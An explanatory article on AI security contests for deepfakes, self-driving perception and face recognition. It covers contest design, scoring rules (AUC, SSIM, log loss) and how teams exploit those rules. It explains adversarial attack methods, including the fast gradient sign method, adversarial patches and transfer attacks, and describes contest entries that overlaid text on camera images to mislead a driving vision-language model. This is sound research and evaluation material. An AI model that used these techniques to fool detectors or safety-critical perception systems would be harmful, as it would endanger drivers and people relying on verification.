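# AI security competitions: how contests on deepfakes, driving and face recognition are designed, and what their reports show

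## What is an AI security competition?

An AI security competition is a contest in which teams attack AI systems, defend them, or do both. The organisers set a task, supply the data and rank the teams by a fixed scoring rule. Afterwards, they often publish a report on the results and the leading methods. Such contests have covered deepfakes (images, videos or recordings of a person made or altered with AI), the software that self-driving cars use to analyse the road, and face recognition.

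Organisers hold these competitions because a model's security is hard to test. Engineers normally judge a machine-learning model by its error on test data that resemble its training data, but an attacker can send it different data. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), their report on a contest at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a defence may withstand every attack its inventor tried and still fail against one the inventor did not think of. In a contest, the attacks come from independent teams who want to win. Kurakin and colleagues considered the resulting evidence weaker than a mathematical proof but much stronger than a defender's test of their own work.

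### Three forms of contest

In a defence-only contest, teams build a detector and the organisers supply the fakes or attacks it has to catch. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which entrants had to tell real faces from manipulated ones in images degraded by noise, blur and compression. The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has run a series of such contests since 2019 on catching people who try to trick face recognition cameras, including a 2021 edition on lifelike 3D masks and a 2023 edition on surveillance cameras, according to *Unified Physical-Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2024).

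In an attack-only contest, the organisers supply the models and the original inputs, and teams alter the inputs until the models give wrong answers. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest of this form on driving models. Teams submit the altered files, so the organisers can score an entry without running the teams' code.

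In a two-sided contest, each side's score depends on the other side's entries. The organisers of the NIPS 2017 contest ran every attack against every defence. In *DFGC 2021* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2021), makers of face swaps and builders of detectors took turns week by week, and each side was scored against the other's latest entries. Scores from such a contest are hard to compare from one round to the next because the opposing entries change.

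### What the systems take in and put out

A deepfake detector gives an image, video or sound recording a score that rises with the likelihood that it is fake. The user picks a threshold and treats everything that scores above it as fake. Some detectors also have to locate the alteration. In one task of ACM Multimedia's *2025 1M-Deepfakes Detection Challenge* (2025), entrants gave the start and end times of the manipulated part of a video.

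A driving perception system takes in camera images and often readings from radar and from LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. It outputs a description of the vehicles, pedestrians, obstacles, lanes and traffic light colours around the car. Other components then work out where the car is, predict how nearby objects will move, and plan a path. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on driving AI, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) stress that an error in one component does not always become an error of the whole car. For instance, object tracking can make up for a missed detection. Some newer contests instead test a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. In the contest that Zhang and colleagues describe, the model received six camera views of a scene and a question about it.

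A face recognition system uses a neural network to turn a picture of a face into a list of numbers, called its features. The system compares this list with the one on file for a known person, commonly by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The result is a similarity score, which becomes a match or a refusal once the operator has set a threshold. The system is vulnerable at the camera to presentation attacks, in which someone shows it a photo, a screen or a mask instead of the real person. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports in its guide to attacks on machine learning that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or held up images and videos of somebody else.

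### How an attack works

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong answer. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces the standard illustration, a photograph of a panda that an image classifier labels a gibbon after a faint alteration. The method comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The paper's demonstration changed each value in the image by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

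The reason such small changes can be enough is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an image has 100,000 values and the weights are typically about 0.01 in size. Changing one value by 0.007 moves the total by only 0.00007, but changing every value by 0.007, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the total by 7. Random noise of the same size moves it far less because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. NIST mentions another possible explanation, that models rely on image features that don't match human perception.

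In a deep network, an attacker finds the right direction for each pixel with the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering that pixel's value would increase the model's error, and how steeply. The simplest gradient-based attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel at once:

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ the correct label, $J$ the model's error and $\varepsilon$ the limit on how much any pixel may change. Stronger versions take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and bring any pixel that exceeds the limit back within it. With a limit of 8 brightness levels, a pixel that started at 120 must end between 112 and 128. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports better results from many small steps than from a single step.

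An adversarial patch is a printed or pasted pattern that fools a model when it appears in the scene, and it need not be faint. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table, and an image classifier labelled the photo "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker beside the banana, the classifier labelled the photo "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had optimised the sticker over many images while shifting, turning and resizing it at random, so it did not depend on one background or camera angle. The sticker was also much more effective than a picture of a real toaster. Patches are the more worrying kind of attack for driving and face recognition because an attacker can stick one on a road sign or wear it, without having to alter the digital image.

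How much the attacker knows about the target model matters a great deal. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters, as the gradient method above requires. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the inside of the model. Kurakin and colleagues further divide black-box attacks by whether the attacker can send the model inputs and see its outputs. Such queries help a good deal. NIST notes that recent techniques can fool a classifier with typically fewer than 1,000 of them.

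An attacker who cannot look inside the target can still use gradients by building the attack on a surrogate model, one whose insides the attacker can see. The attacker then hopes the attack will transfer, meaning that it will also succeed on a model other than the one it was built on. Brown and colleagues tested their patches this way, building them on four classifiers and trying them on a fifth. Attackers often use several surrogates at once, reasoning that an image that fools all of them probably exploits a weakness they share with the target. However, Kurakin and colleagues put the share of adversarial examples that transfer anywhere from a few per cent to almost all, depending on the models and the data.

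Goodfellow and colleagues give a small example of how unevenly attacks can transfer between networks. They tested two networks that recognise handwritten digits, an ordinary one and one hardened by training on adversarial examples. Attacks built on the ordinary network made the hardened one misclassify 19.6% of images. Attacks built on the hardened network made the ordinary one misclassify 40.9%, but the hardened network itself misclassified only 17.9%. A high transfer rate may therefore be due more to a weak target than to a clever attack.

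Organisers can design a contest entirely around transfer, which is whether an attack works on models the attacker hasn't seen, by withholding some models. In AADD-2026, a contest on fooling deepfake detectors, teams received two of eight trained classifiers, while six classifiers decided the score, according to the organisers' page, ACM Multimedia's *2nd Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors*.

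### Two measures: AUC and SSIM

Detection contests often rank entries by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random real item. Suppose a detector gives three real images the scores 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, and three fakes the scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, where a higher score means "more likely fake". There are nine pairs of one fake and one real image. The fake at 0.5 scores above two of the real images, and the fakes at 0.7 and 0.9 score above all three. The detector has ranked eight of the nine pairs correctly, so its AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half a correct pair. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

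AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the same detector halved every score, its AUC would still be 0.89, but a user who called everything above 0.5 a fake would catch none. Hopf and colleagues chose AUC because a threshold that suits one set of images may be wrong for the next. But even when a detector has a good AUC, somebody still has to find a working threshold before it is useful.

Attack contests need a different measure, because an attacker could fool any detector by painting the picture black. SSIM, or structural similarity, measures how alike two images are by comparing brightness, contrast and structure in small windows across them, and a score of 1 means they are identical. *MIG-COW* (2026), a paper on attacking deepfake detectors, gives the scoring formula of AADD-2025, the forerunner of AADD-2026. For each detector that classified an altered fake as real, the team earned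 the SSIM between the altered image and the original. It earned nothing for the other detectors. With four detectors, an alteration with an SSIM of 0.9 that fools three of them earns 2.7 points, while one with an SSIM of 0.7 that fools all four earns 2.8. Battiato, Casu and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* (2025) that the leading teams kept SSIM between 0.74 and 0.93.

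### From registration to the published report

Entering a contest is easy. To enter AADD-2026, a team emailed the organisers its name, members and institution. The later stages are well documented for the NTIRE 2026 contest on deepfake detection, which had 337 participants and was won by the team ShallowReal.

ShallowReal and its rivals began with 1,000 training images, half real and half fake, and could add public datasets. They also received 100 validation images without the answers, and uploaded their predictions for these to Codabench, a website that hosts contests, to get interim scores. Many contests show such scores on a public leaderboard. Organisers may limit access to it, because a team with unlimited tries could tune its entry to the leaderboard's answers instead of to the task. The driving contest that Zhang and colleagues describe updated its leaderboard hourly and allowed each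 team two entries a day.

The final test followed in two stages. A public test set is test data whose scores contestants see during the contest, whether or not they get the files. Here the organisers released the files, 1,000 images, 24 hours before the deadline and accepted one entry per team. The images included a face-swapping method and several kinds of damage that were not in the training data. ShallowReal scored an AUC of 0.9218, just behind AntInternational with 0.9234.

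Teams also submitted their code and trained models, and the organisers ran the top seven on a private test set, which is test data that organisers keep to themselves and use to set or check the final ranking. The private set added a further face-swapping method and two more unusual kinds of damage. ShallowReal's score fell only to 0.9168, while AntInternational's fell to 0.8691, which put it third. The private score took precedence, so a team that had been second on the public test set won the contest. Hopf and colleagues saw no major shifts in ranking overall and did not suspect any team of training on the test images.

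The last step is the report. For NTIRE 2026, the organisers wrote up the rules, data and results, and the teams described their own methods, so most explanations of why a method worked come from the people who built it. Some organisers require teams to submit a technical report to be ranked. In the CVPR 2026 contest, Zhang and colleagues removed the third- and seventh-place entries because their teams had missed the deadline for this report.

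### Timeline

The NIPS 2017 contest ran from July to October 2017. Facebook created the Deepfake Detection Challenge in September 2019, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) charts its scores from December 2019 to March 2020. DFGC followed in 2021. *Artificial Intelligence Security Competition (AISC)* (2022), a December 2022 report by Dong, Chen and colleagues, describes the three-track contest on deepfakes, driving and face recognition. Ant Group's *The Global AI Defense Challenge 2025 Launched to Fight Bad AI* (2025) announced a contest for July to September 2025, and AADD-2025 and the 1M-Deepfakes Detection Challenge were part of the ACM Multimedia conference that October. The 2026 contests include NTIRE's deepfake contest, whose report appeared in April; the CVPR driving contest, held from March to May; and AADD-2026.

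## How are the tracks for deepfakes, driving and face recognition designed?

The Artificial Intelligence Security Competition (AISC), whose report appeared in December 2022, had separate tracks for deepfakes, driving and face recognition, each with its own rules and top-ranking teams. Its organisers were Zhongguancun Laboratory, the China Industrial Control Systems Cyber Emergency Response Team, Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the company RealAI. They ran it as part of the Zhongguancun International Frontier Technology Innovation Competition to speed up research on AI security, according to Dong and colleagues.

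Separate tracks make sense because attacks differ by domain. A deepfake is itself the attack, and a detector defends against it. Someone attacking a car's driving system can paint a sign or confuse a sensor, but usually cannot edit the camera's images. Someone attacking face recognition may hold a mask up to the camera or alter a digital photo. The rules of single-domain contests reflect these differences.

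### Deepfakes

Most deepfake contests test defence. Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge offered $1 million in prizes for the best detectors, and AI Singapore's later Trusted Media Challenge offered up to $500,000. Both organisers altered part of their test videos with common video-processing steps to imitate real conditions. *Assessment Framework for Deepfake Detection in Real-world Situations* (2023) argues that this processing did little to separate the stronger detectors from the weaker ones.

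The DeeperForensics Challenge 2020 used a dataset of 60,000 videos. The organisers evaluated the teams' models online, on a private test set with videos from several sources and many kinds of distortion. Withholding these videos prevents teams from labelling them by eye or training on them. *DeeperForensics Challenge 2020 on Real-World Face Forgery Detection* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reports that 115 participants registered but only 25 teams made a valid submission.

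Deepfake detection is easy to test because organisers can easily make fakes. They run existing face-swapping programs on real footage, so they know which files are fake. A digital test is also fairly realistic, since detectors in everyday use receive files too. It is harder to test how detectors will handle fakes from programs that did not exist during their training. Organisers simulate this by leaving some forgery methods out of the training data.

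The choice of test images can greatly affect a deepfake detector's score. In *Contrastive Pseudo Learning for Open-World DeepFake Attribution*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a detector on real faces and on fakes from eight forgery methods. Its AUC was 0.9995 on the same kinds of images, but 0.739 on fakes from 12 other methods mixed with real faces from a different video collection. Because the real faces had changed too, the new forgery methods may not account for the whole drop. Still, a contest that tested detectors only on the kinds of images they were trained on would probably end in a near tie, with every good detector's AUC close to 1.

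In contests that test attacks on deepfake detectors, such as AADD-2026, the teams alter the images, and the organisers hold back detectors instead of forgery methods.

### From detection to attribution

Sun and colleagues were mainly interested in attribution, the harder task of working out which method produced a fake. They argue that it could be useful in legal proceedings and helps explain why a face is fake. Four of them, Zhimin Sun, Shen Chen, Taiping Yao and Shouhong Ding, also co-wrote the AISC report, which has 52 authors. However, the attribution paper's acknowledgements do not mention the competition, and shared authors are not enough to show that the work grew out of it.

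Their benchmark gives a model 1,500 labelled images from each of eight forgery methods. It also provides unlabelled images, 500 from each of those methods and 1,500 from each of 12 new ones. StyleGAN2 counts as two of the new methods because its images come from two datasets. The model must assign the familiar fakes to the right method and sort the unfamiliar ones into groups, one for each method. Because the model isn't given the names of the new methods, the scoring procedure finds the best match between its groups and the true methods, then counts the correct images. The researchers set the number of groups to the true number of methods, which an investigator in a real case would not know.

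A model trained only on the labelled images got 99.96% of the familiar fakes right and 40.96% of the new ones. The researchers' own system scored 97.50% on the familiar fakes and 71.89% on the new ones. A model trained with labels for everything reached 95.36% on the new methods. Adding real faces to the collection lowered the accuracy of the researchers' system on the new classes to 59.92%.

The system looks for pairs of unlabelled images that seem to come from the same method. It compares faces both whole and patch by patch, because some methods change only the area around the mouth while others generate every pixel. If both comparisons match an image with the same partner, training pulls the two images' features closer together. The system also predicts a label for each unlabelled image and gives uncertain predictions less weight. Matching on whole faces alone gave 66.32% on the new methods.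 Requiring the two comparisons to agree raised this to 68.16%, and adding the predicted labels raised it to the final 71.89%.

Attribution may also improve detection. When Sun and colleagues trained the ordinary detector to name the forgery method instead of just answering "real" or "fake", its AUC on the unfamiliar images rose from 0.739 to 0.765. Their full system reached 0.860, but it had also trained on unlabelled images that the other two detectors did not get, so much of the larger gain may come from the extra data.

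Later benchmarks have mostly grown in size. *Open-World Deepfake Attribution via Confidence-Aware Asymmetric Learning* (2025) doubles the number of forgery methods to 40 and puts all real faces into one class. The 2023 version put real faces from the two video collections into separate classes, so a model could earn points for telling the collections apart, which has nothing to do with forgery.

*DeepfakeGenome* (2026), from Tencent Youtu Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, covers 100 forgery methods and contains 2 million images. The two groups say they built it because detectors already score close to the maximum on the usual real-or-fake benchmarks. If so, those benchmarks are probably too easy, because the winner of the NTIRE 2026 contest had an AUC of only about 0.92. NTIRE's test sets contained only two face-swapping methods that were missing from the training data. With a collection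 of 100 methods, organisers could keep dozens out of the training data.

*DeepfakeGenome* also introduces retrieval-based attribution, in which a system searches registered examples for the closest match to a fake. This works like a blacklist, in that once somebody has registered a forgery method, the system should recognise other fakes made with it.

### Driving

The SafeBench challenge had two tracks for attackers and two for defenders. It was part of a workshop on 19 June 2023 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, according to CVPR's *Secure and Safe Autonomous Driving Workshop and Challenge (SSAD)*. Teams submitted their work as a Docker image, a package containing a program and everything it needs to run, so the organisers could run every entry themselves.

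Two of the tracks concerned perception. SafeBench's *Challenge Tracks* describes the attackers' task as designing textures, or surface patterns, for traffic objects such as stop signs so that object detectors fail. These textures work like an adversarial patch that covers the whole object. The targets included Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions of an image and then classifies them, and SSD and YOLOv5, which do both in one step. The organisers left the list of targets open, so entering a texture tuned to one detector was risky.

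In the defenders' perception track, teams built a detector that had to keep working when a stop sign or a nearby vehicle carried a texture designed to fool it. The organisers scored both tracks by mean average precision, which is high when a detector finds the right objects and draws accurate boxes around them, so attackers tried to lower it and defenders tried to raise it. The attackers faced detectors that the organisers had chosen rather than the defenders' entries, so the two sides did not compete against each other as they did in DFGC 2021.

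The attack track's description sets no limit on how strange a texture may look. A texture that made a stop sign unrecognisable to human drivers too would be more vandalism than an attack on AI. The deepfake attack contests address this by including image similarity in the score.

The other two tracks concerned planning, the part of the software that decides where the car goes. Attackers designed traffic situations meant to make the car crash or fail to finish its route. Defenders wrote driving programs to handle such situations. In both tracks the organisers combined five measures into one score: how often the car collided, how far it drove off the road, how far it strayed from its route, how much of the route it left unfinished, and how long it took.

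For the planning defence track, SafeBench assumed that the car had perfect information about its own position, the surrounding vehicles, the traffic lights and the planned route. This makes it easier to tell why a car crashed, since a perception error cannot be the cause. But it also means that perception and planning are tested separately, so an entrant can win the perception track with a texture that hides a stop sign without anyone finding out whether a car would have driven through the junction.

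Other driving contests focus more on attacks. The AutoDriving CTF took place in 2021 at DEF CON 29, a hacker conference. In a CTF, or "capture the flag", teams solve a series of security puzzles. The Dark Tangent's announcement on the conference forum, *AutoDriving CTF at DEF CON 29*, mentioned camouflage stickers that interfere with vehicle detection, road graffiti that disturbs lane keeping, and manipulated sensors.

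The organisers turned these threats into simulator puzzles, including feeding a car false GPS or LiDAR signals and misleading its lane detection. More than 100 teams took part. Shen and colleagues, who supplied the simulation platform, later asked the five winning teams what they thought of it. All five found it helpful, but two suggested offering it as an online service because it needed so much computing power, especially from graphics processors. The computing power needed to run a simulator is therefore a barrier to entering driving contests, even when no real car is involved.

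Software engineers hold a similar contest without a hostile attacker. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* (2023) reports on the third year of a competition between tools for testing self-driving cars, which drew six entries. The aim is close to that of SafeBench's planning attack track, since a useful test exposes a failure. But each team enters a tool that can keep producing tests, whereas an attack contest may receive only a fixed set of hostile inputs.

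Driving contests probably favour attack because attack contests are easier to enter. An attacker can submit a sign texture or a set of altered images, while a defender must supply software that runs inside the organisers' system. Good object detectors to attack are also freely available. Organisers use simulation because testing stickers in real traffic would be dangerous. The CVPR 2026 driving contest used no simulator. Zhang and colleagues explain that teams altered the camera images directly, could add text only at the end of the question, and knew in the first phase which model they were attacking.

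### Face recognition

Some face recognition contests cover attacks made in front of the camera, known as presentation attacks, and others cover attacks made in the image file. Contests on presentation attacks mostly test defence. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' series of these contests began with one on detectors that combine several kinds of camera image. It drew more than 300 entrants worldwide, and most finalists came from industry. The 2020 edition dealt with racial bias. According to *Unified Physical-Digital Attack Detection Challenge*, 340 teams took part in that edition's development phase, but only 11 reached the final in the track for a single kind of image and 8 in the track for several kinds. The 2021 edition, on 3D masks, attracted 195 teams.

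*Review of Face Presentation Attack Detection Competitions* (2021) describes the two stages of the 2021 contest. From 19 April to 10 June, teams trained their detectors on labelled images, uploaded predictions for a second, unlabelled set, and saw their scores immediately on a public leaderboard. On 10 June the organisers released the labels for the second set, together with an unlabelled test set, and teams had ten days to finish. The organisers then reran the best programs and based the final ranking on the results they could confirm.

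The organizers of the face recognition contest ranked teams by the average of two error rates: the share of attacks that a detector accepts as real faces and the share of real faces that it rejects as attacks. Both rates come from ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard for testing such systems, and two other contests in 2020 and 2021 had used them. Deepfake and driving contests have not settled on a shared standard to the same degree.

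Practical reasons again favour defence, because a presentation attack needs a physical mask or print, a camera and somebody to stand in front of it. Recording many such attacks once and sending everyone the recordings is much simpler for organisers than having each team post its own masks. The drawback is that the recorded attacks are fixed before the detectors exist, whereas a real attacker who failed with one mask could make another.

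Contests on the recognition model itself test attacks, because teams need only edited photos to enter. In the face recognition track of MLSEC 2022, a contest on evading machine-learning systems, teams altered a photo of one person until a model identified it as someone else. According to *Face Pasting Attack* (2022), an entrant's account of the track, the altered photo also had to reach a minimum score for "stealthiness". Teams could not inspect the model, but they could send it images and see the results, as they could with many commercial systems.

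### The designs side by side

The table sets out the main choices. In its perception row, SafeBench's attackers submit textures and its defenders submit detectors.

| Contest | What teams submit | What organisers withhold | Side tested | Setting | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTIRE 2026 (deepfakes) | Predictions, then code and trained models | Test answers and a private test set | Defence | Digital | AUC, with the top seven entries rerun by the organisers |
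| AADD-2026 (deepfakes) | Altered images | Six of eight detectors | Attack | Digital | The six withheld detectors |
| SafeBench, perception (driving) | Textures or an object detector | Part of the list of target detectors | Both, in separate tracks | Simulated | Accuracy of the object detector |
| SafeBench, planning (driving) | Traffic situations or a driving program | Not specified | Both, in separate tracks | Simulated | Five measures of how the car drove |
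| CVPR 2026 (driving) | Altered camera images and questions | Nothing about the model's identity in the first phase | Attack | Digital | The model's answers and the similarity of the images |
| 3D mask contest, 2021 (faces) | Predictions, then code from the best teams | Test answers | Defence | Recordings of physical masks | Average of two error rates, confirmed by the organisers |
| MLSEC 2022 (faces) | Altered photos | The target model | Attack | Digital | The model's confidence and a stealthiness score |

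Only the mask contest involves physical attacks, and the organisers staged those themselves. No team in any of these contests had to print a pattern and show that it still worked in front of a real camera. Software also does nearly all the judging. A similarity or stealthiness score can be used in place of a human observer, but it does not show that a guard or a driver would miss the alteration.

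## How do scoring rules shape what contestants build?

Software does nearly all the judging, so organisers have to define a good detector or a good attack with a formula, and teams then work on whatever raises their score. In DFGC 2021, for example, the winning face-swap makers ran their images through a smoothing filter to raise their noise score, one of four parts of the total, as they explained in the report by Peng and colleagues. The rules allowed this, but a better noise score does not necessarily mean a more convincing face swap.

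### Accuracy and false alarms

The simplest score for a detector is accuracy, the share of items it labels correctly, but it is misleading when one class is much larger than the other. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) reports that 100,000 of the 119,154 training clips in Facebook's contest were fake. A program that called every clip fake would be 84% accurate on that set. Facebook avoided the problem by making its test sets half real and half fake.

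Another remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real items passed. A program that calls everything fake scores only 50%. The 2025 SAFE challenge on AI-generated video used this score for its final ranking. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams had to label each video "real" or "generated", so choosing a threshold was part of the task. DASH and LEmma1727 tied on AUC at 0.88, but their balanced accuracies were 0.84 and 0.82.

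SAFE scored detectors by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the rates of missed fakes and false alarms. Many entries made the two kinds of error about equally often, which is usually sensible under that score but unsuitable for a website that checks millions of mostly genuine videos. GRIP-UNINA had the highest balanced accuracy, 0.86, but its detector flagged 12% of real videos as fake. None of the detectors worked well with a false alarm rate below 1%, and the scoring gave teams little reason to aim for that.

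Dolhansky and colleagues point out that fewer than one video in a million online may be a deepfake. They therefore proposed weighted precision, the share of alarms that would be correct if real videos were far more common than in the test set. Suppose GRIP-UNINA's detector checked 1,000 fakes and 1,000 real videos. At its SAFE error rates, it would catch 840 fakes and raise 120 false alarms, so 88% of its alarms would be correct. With 100 times as many real videos, it would raise 12,000 false alarms, and about 7% of its alarms would be correct. Facebook did not rank teams by weighted precision because it can be extremely small and somewhat noisy.

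A threshold that works on unaltered videos can also work poorly on processed ones. On unaltered SAFE videos, the team ISPL-Realynx caught 86% of the fakes and passed 84% of the real videos. In the task with compressed, blurred or otherwise processed videos, it still caught 82% of the fakes but passed only 59% of the real ones. In that task, GRIP-UNINA passed 82% of the real videos, but the share of fakes it caught fell from 84% to 66%.

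### Log loss: the cost of a confident mistake

Facebook ranked its teams by log loss, and so did the organisers of the DeeperForensics Challenge 2020, as Jiang and colleagues report. The detector gives each video a probability of being fake, and its log loss depends on how much probability it gave to the correct answer:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of videos and $p_i$ is the probability the detector assigned to the correct answer for video $i$. If the detector gives a real video a 0.2 probability of being fake, $p_i$ is 0.8. Lower scores are better, and a detector that answers 0.5 every time scores 0.69.

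Suppose a detector is scored by log loss, where lower is better, on ten videos. On nine of them it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, for a loss of about 0.01 each. The tenth video is a fake, but the detector gives that a probability of 0.01. This one mistake adds a loss of 4.61 and brings the average for all ten videos to 0.47. Another detector, which gives less extreme probabilities, assigns the correct answer 0.8 on eight videos and 0.4 on the other two. It makes two mistakes instead of one, but its average loss is lower, at 0.36.

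If the first detector had put the chance at 0.001 instead of 0.01, its log loss would have been 0.70, worse than that of a program that answers 0.5 every time, even though the detector was right on nine videos out of ten. A probability of exactly zero for the correct answer would make the loss infinite, so the scoring software caps the loss at a very large value, according to *Deepfakes Detection with Automatic Face Weighting* (2020).

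In Facebook's contest, about 40% of the log losses on the private test set were worse than 0.69, the score a team would get by submitting 0.5 for every video.

Engineers commonly train detectors by minimising log loss too, as in *Deepfake Detection* (2023), a paper on combining several networks. But a team can also lower its log loss after training by changing how confident its predictions are. One team did this in Facebook's contest, according to a copy of its notes on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The notes appear to be from NTechLab, which finished third. The team had trained on blends of different images, a technique called mixup, and this made its predictions not confident enough for a good log loss, so it applied a formula that made them more confident. When averaging predictions across a video's frames, it also gave less weight to those near 0.5.

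The contest's winner, Selim Seferbekov, also worked on the averaging. According to a copy of the winner's notes on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, combining 32 frames in a different way improved one model's public log loss from 0.25 to 0.22, a large gain for a change that required no retraining.

Greater confidence improves a detector's log loss only when the detector is usually right. Half of Facebook's private test set was videos from the internet, which differed from the training data. Among the top five teams, NTechLab had the best log loss on the organisers' videos, 0.1703, and the worst on the internet videos, 0.7039. Seferbekov came fourth on the organisers' videos, with 0.1983, but had the best result on the internet videos, 0.6605, and won overall.

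NTechLab's detector had a slightly worse log loss on internet videos than a constant answer of 0.5. It could still pick out some fakes. At a threshold strict enough to catch only a tenth of them, 98% of the videos it flagged were fake. Its scores ranked the videos usefully but were too confident. The added confidence may not be the whole explanation, since the five teams also used different models.

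### AUC: a good order without a good threshold

AUC depends only on the order of a team's predictions, so the team cannot improve it by making them all more or less confident. Peng, Xiang and colleagues (*DFGC 2022*, 2022) chose AUC for the second DFGC contest because it works well with unequal numbers of real and fake videos. They also published each detector's errors at a threshold of 0.5, some of which were very high.

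| Team | Test set | AUC | Real clips called fake | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HanChen | Public | 0.9521 | 5.5% | 17.4% |
| leobryan | Public | 0.9565 | 0.4% | 62.8% |
| guanjz | Private | 0.8670 | 27.2% | 19.3% |
| jiachenlei | Private | 0.8665 | 2.3% | 49.1% |

On the public test set, leobryan's detector had a slightly higher AUC than HanChen's but missed 62.8% of the fakes, or about 880 of 1,399 clips. It wrongly flagged only about three of the 829 real clips. Its balanced accuracy works out at 68%, against 89% for HanChen's, so a contest that used SAFE's score would have put HanChen far ahead.

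Such a gap arises when a detector scores most fakes low but real clips even lower. A lower threshold would catch more of the fakes, but choosing it requires labelled examples that resemble the videos the detector will process.

The private test set decided the final ranking, and guanjz beat jiachenlei to third place by an AUC margin of 0.0005. At the 0.5 threshold, guanjz's detector called more than a quarter of the real clips fake, while jiachenlei's missed almost half of the fakes. A news agency and a court might reasonably disagree about which is worse, but the two detectors have practically the same AUC.

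AUC also changes how a failed prediction affects the score. Detectors often returned exactly 0.5 when something went wrong, for instance when they found no face. Under log loss this is a safe answer, because the loss is 0.69 whether the clip is real or fake. Under AUC the effect depends on the detector's other scores. If nearly all of them are below 0.5, a real clip with no visible face will rank among the most likely fakes. OPDAI returned exactly 0.5 for 23% of the clips that the organisers collected from apps and YouTube, and still came second overall.

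### Multiplying: the CVPR 2026 driving contest

In the CVPR 2026 contest on driving models, teams had to make a model answer questions wrongly without changing its input too much. Zhang and colleagues give this formula for one question:

$$\text{score} = (100 - G) \times S \times 0.99^{L}$$

$G$ is the mark out of 100 that a language model gave the answer for correctness. $S$ is the similarity between the original and altered images, averaged over the six camera views, and $L$ is the number of characters the team added to the question. The organisers averaged the results over the questions in each scene, then over all scenes.

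Suppose the judge gives an answer 40 for correctness, so the attack term is 60, and the similarity is 0.92. Without a suffix, the team earns 60 × 0.92 = 55.2 points. With a 5-character suffix it earns about 52.5, and with a 50-character suffix about 33.4. To match its score without a suffix, the team would have to raise the attack term from 60 to about 99 with the 50-character suffix, which means an almost entirely wrong answer, but only to about 63 with the 5-character one.

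Each added character therefore lowers the score about as much as a 1% loss of similarity, and four of the five leading teams whose methods Zhang and colleagues describe submitted the questions without any suffix. The fifth, team_tong, added only very short ones, such as "No." and "None.". In its own tests, it estimated a score of 86.58 with its best set of suffixes and 85.70 without any, a gain of only 0.88 points.

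Altering the images offered a better trade-off. The organisers compared the images' features rather than their pixels, much as a face recognition system does, and features can stay similar even when a person would notice the change at once. The winning team, MR-CAS, put three lines of yellow text with a black outline on every camera view, and by its own measurement the similarity was still about 0.92. In its local test, blurring important objects gave an attack term of about 25 with almost no loss of similarity. Adding the text raised the attack term to 46, which more than made up for the 7% drop in similarity.

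Another team, team_hymeng, adjusted the size of its text to raise its score. Letters 12 pixels high earned 60.63 points, while 8-pixel letters earned 56.70 and 18-pixel letters earned 57.63. Each figure comes from a single submission, and scores could vary slightly between runs, so the best size is uncertain. The team was looking for the point where larger letters began to lose more points for similarity than they gained for wrong answers. The score did not depend on whether a passenger would notice the text.

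Averaging similarity across camera views adds another loophole, because an entry could reach 0.92 by leaving five views untouched and letting the sixth fall to 0.52. Averaging over questions also gives a wrong answer about a parked car the same weight as one about an imminent collision.

A team could also score well above zero without attacking. In the second phase, team_hymeng submitted unaltered images and questions and earned 36.71 points, because the driving models already got many answers wrong. A score of 60 in that phase is therefore better read as a gain of about 23 points over making no attack than as 60% success.

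Teams saw only the total score, so they built their own estimates of it, which could mislead them. When team_tong gave much more weight to questions about the car's own actions, its estimate rose from 65.72 to 84.23, but its official score fell from 71.25 to 62.37. The team concluded that it had tailored the attack too closely to the model it could study. The team also found that a common measure of word overlap rated short wrong answers as almost perfect attacks, while the official judge rated them much lower. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests show teams separate results for wrong answers, image similarity and suffix length.

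### Adding: the two DFGC contests

The organisers of DFGC 2021 added the parts of the score for face swaps instead of multiplying them:

$$\text{score} = \text{SSIM} + \text{noise score} + \text{identity similarity} + 2 \times (1 - \text{mean AUC})$$

SSIM compared the finished image with the original photo. The noise score was lower for grainier images. A face recognition network measured identity similarity by comparing the new face with that of the person it was meant to show. The last part of the score used the average AUC of the opposing teams' detectors, so face-swap makers scored higher when those detectors did badly.

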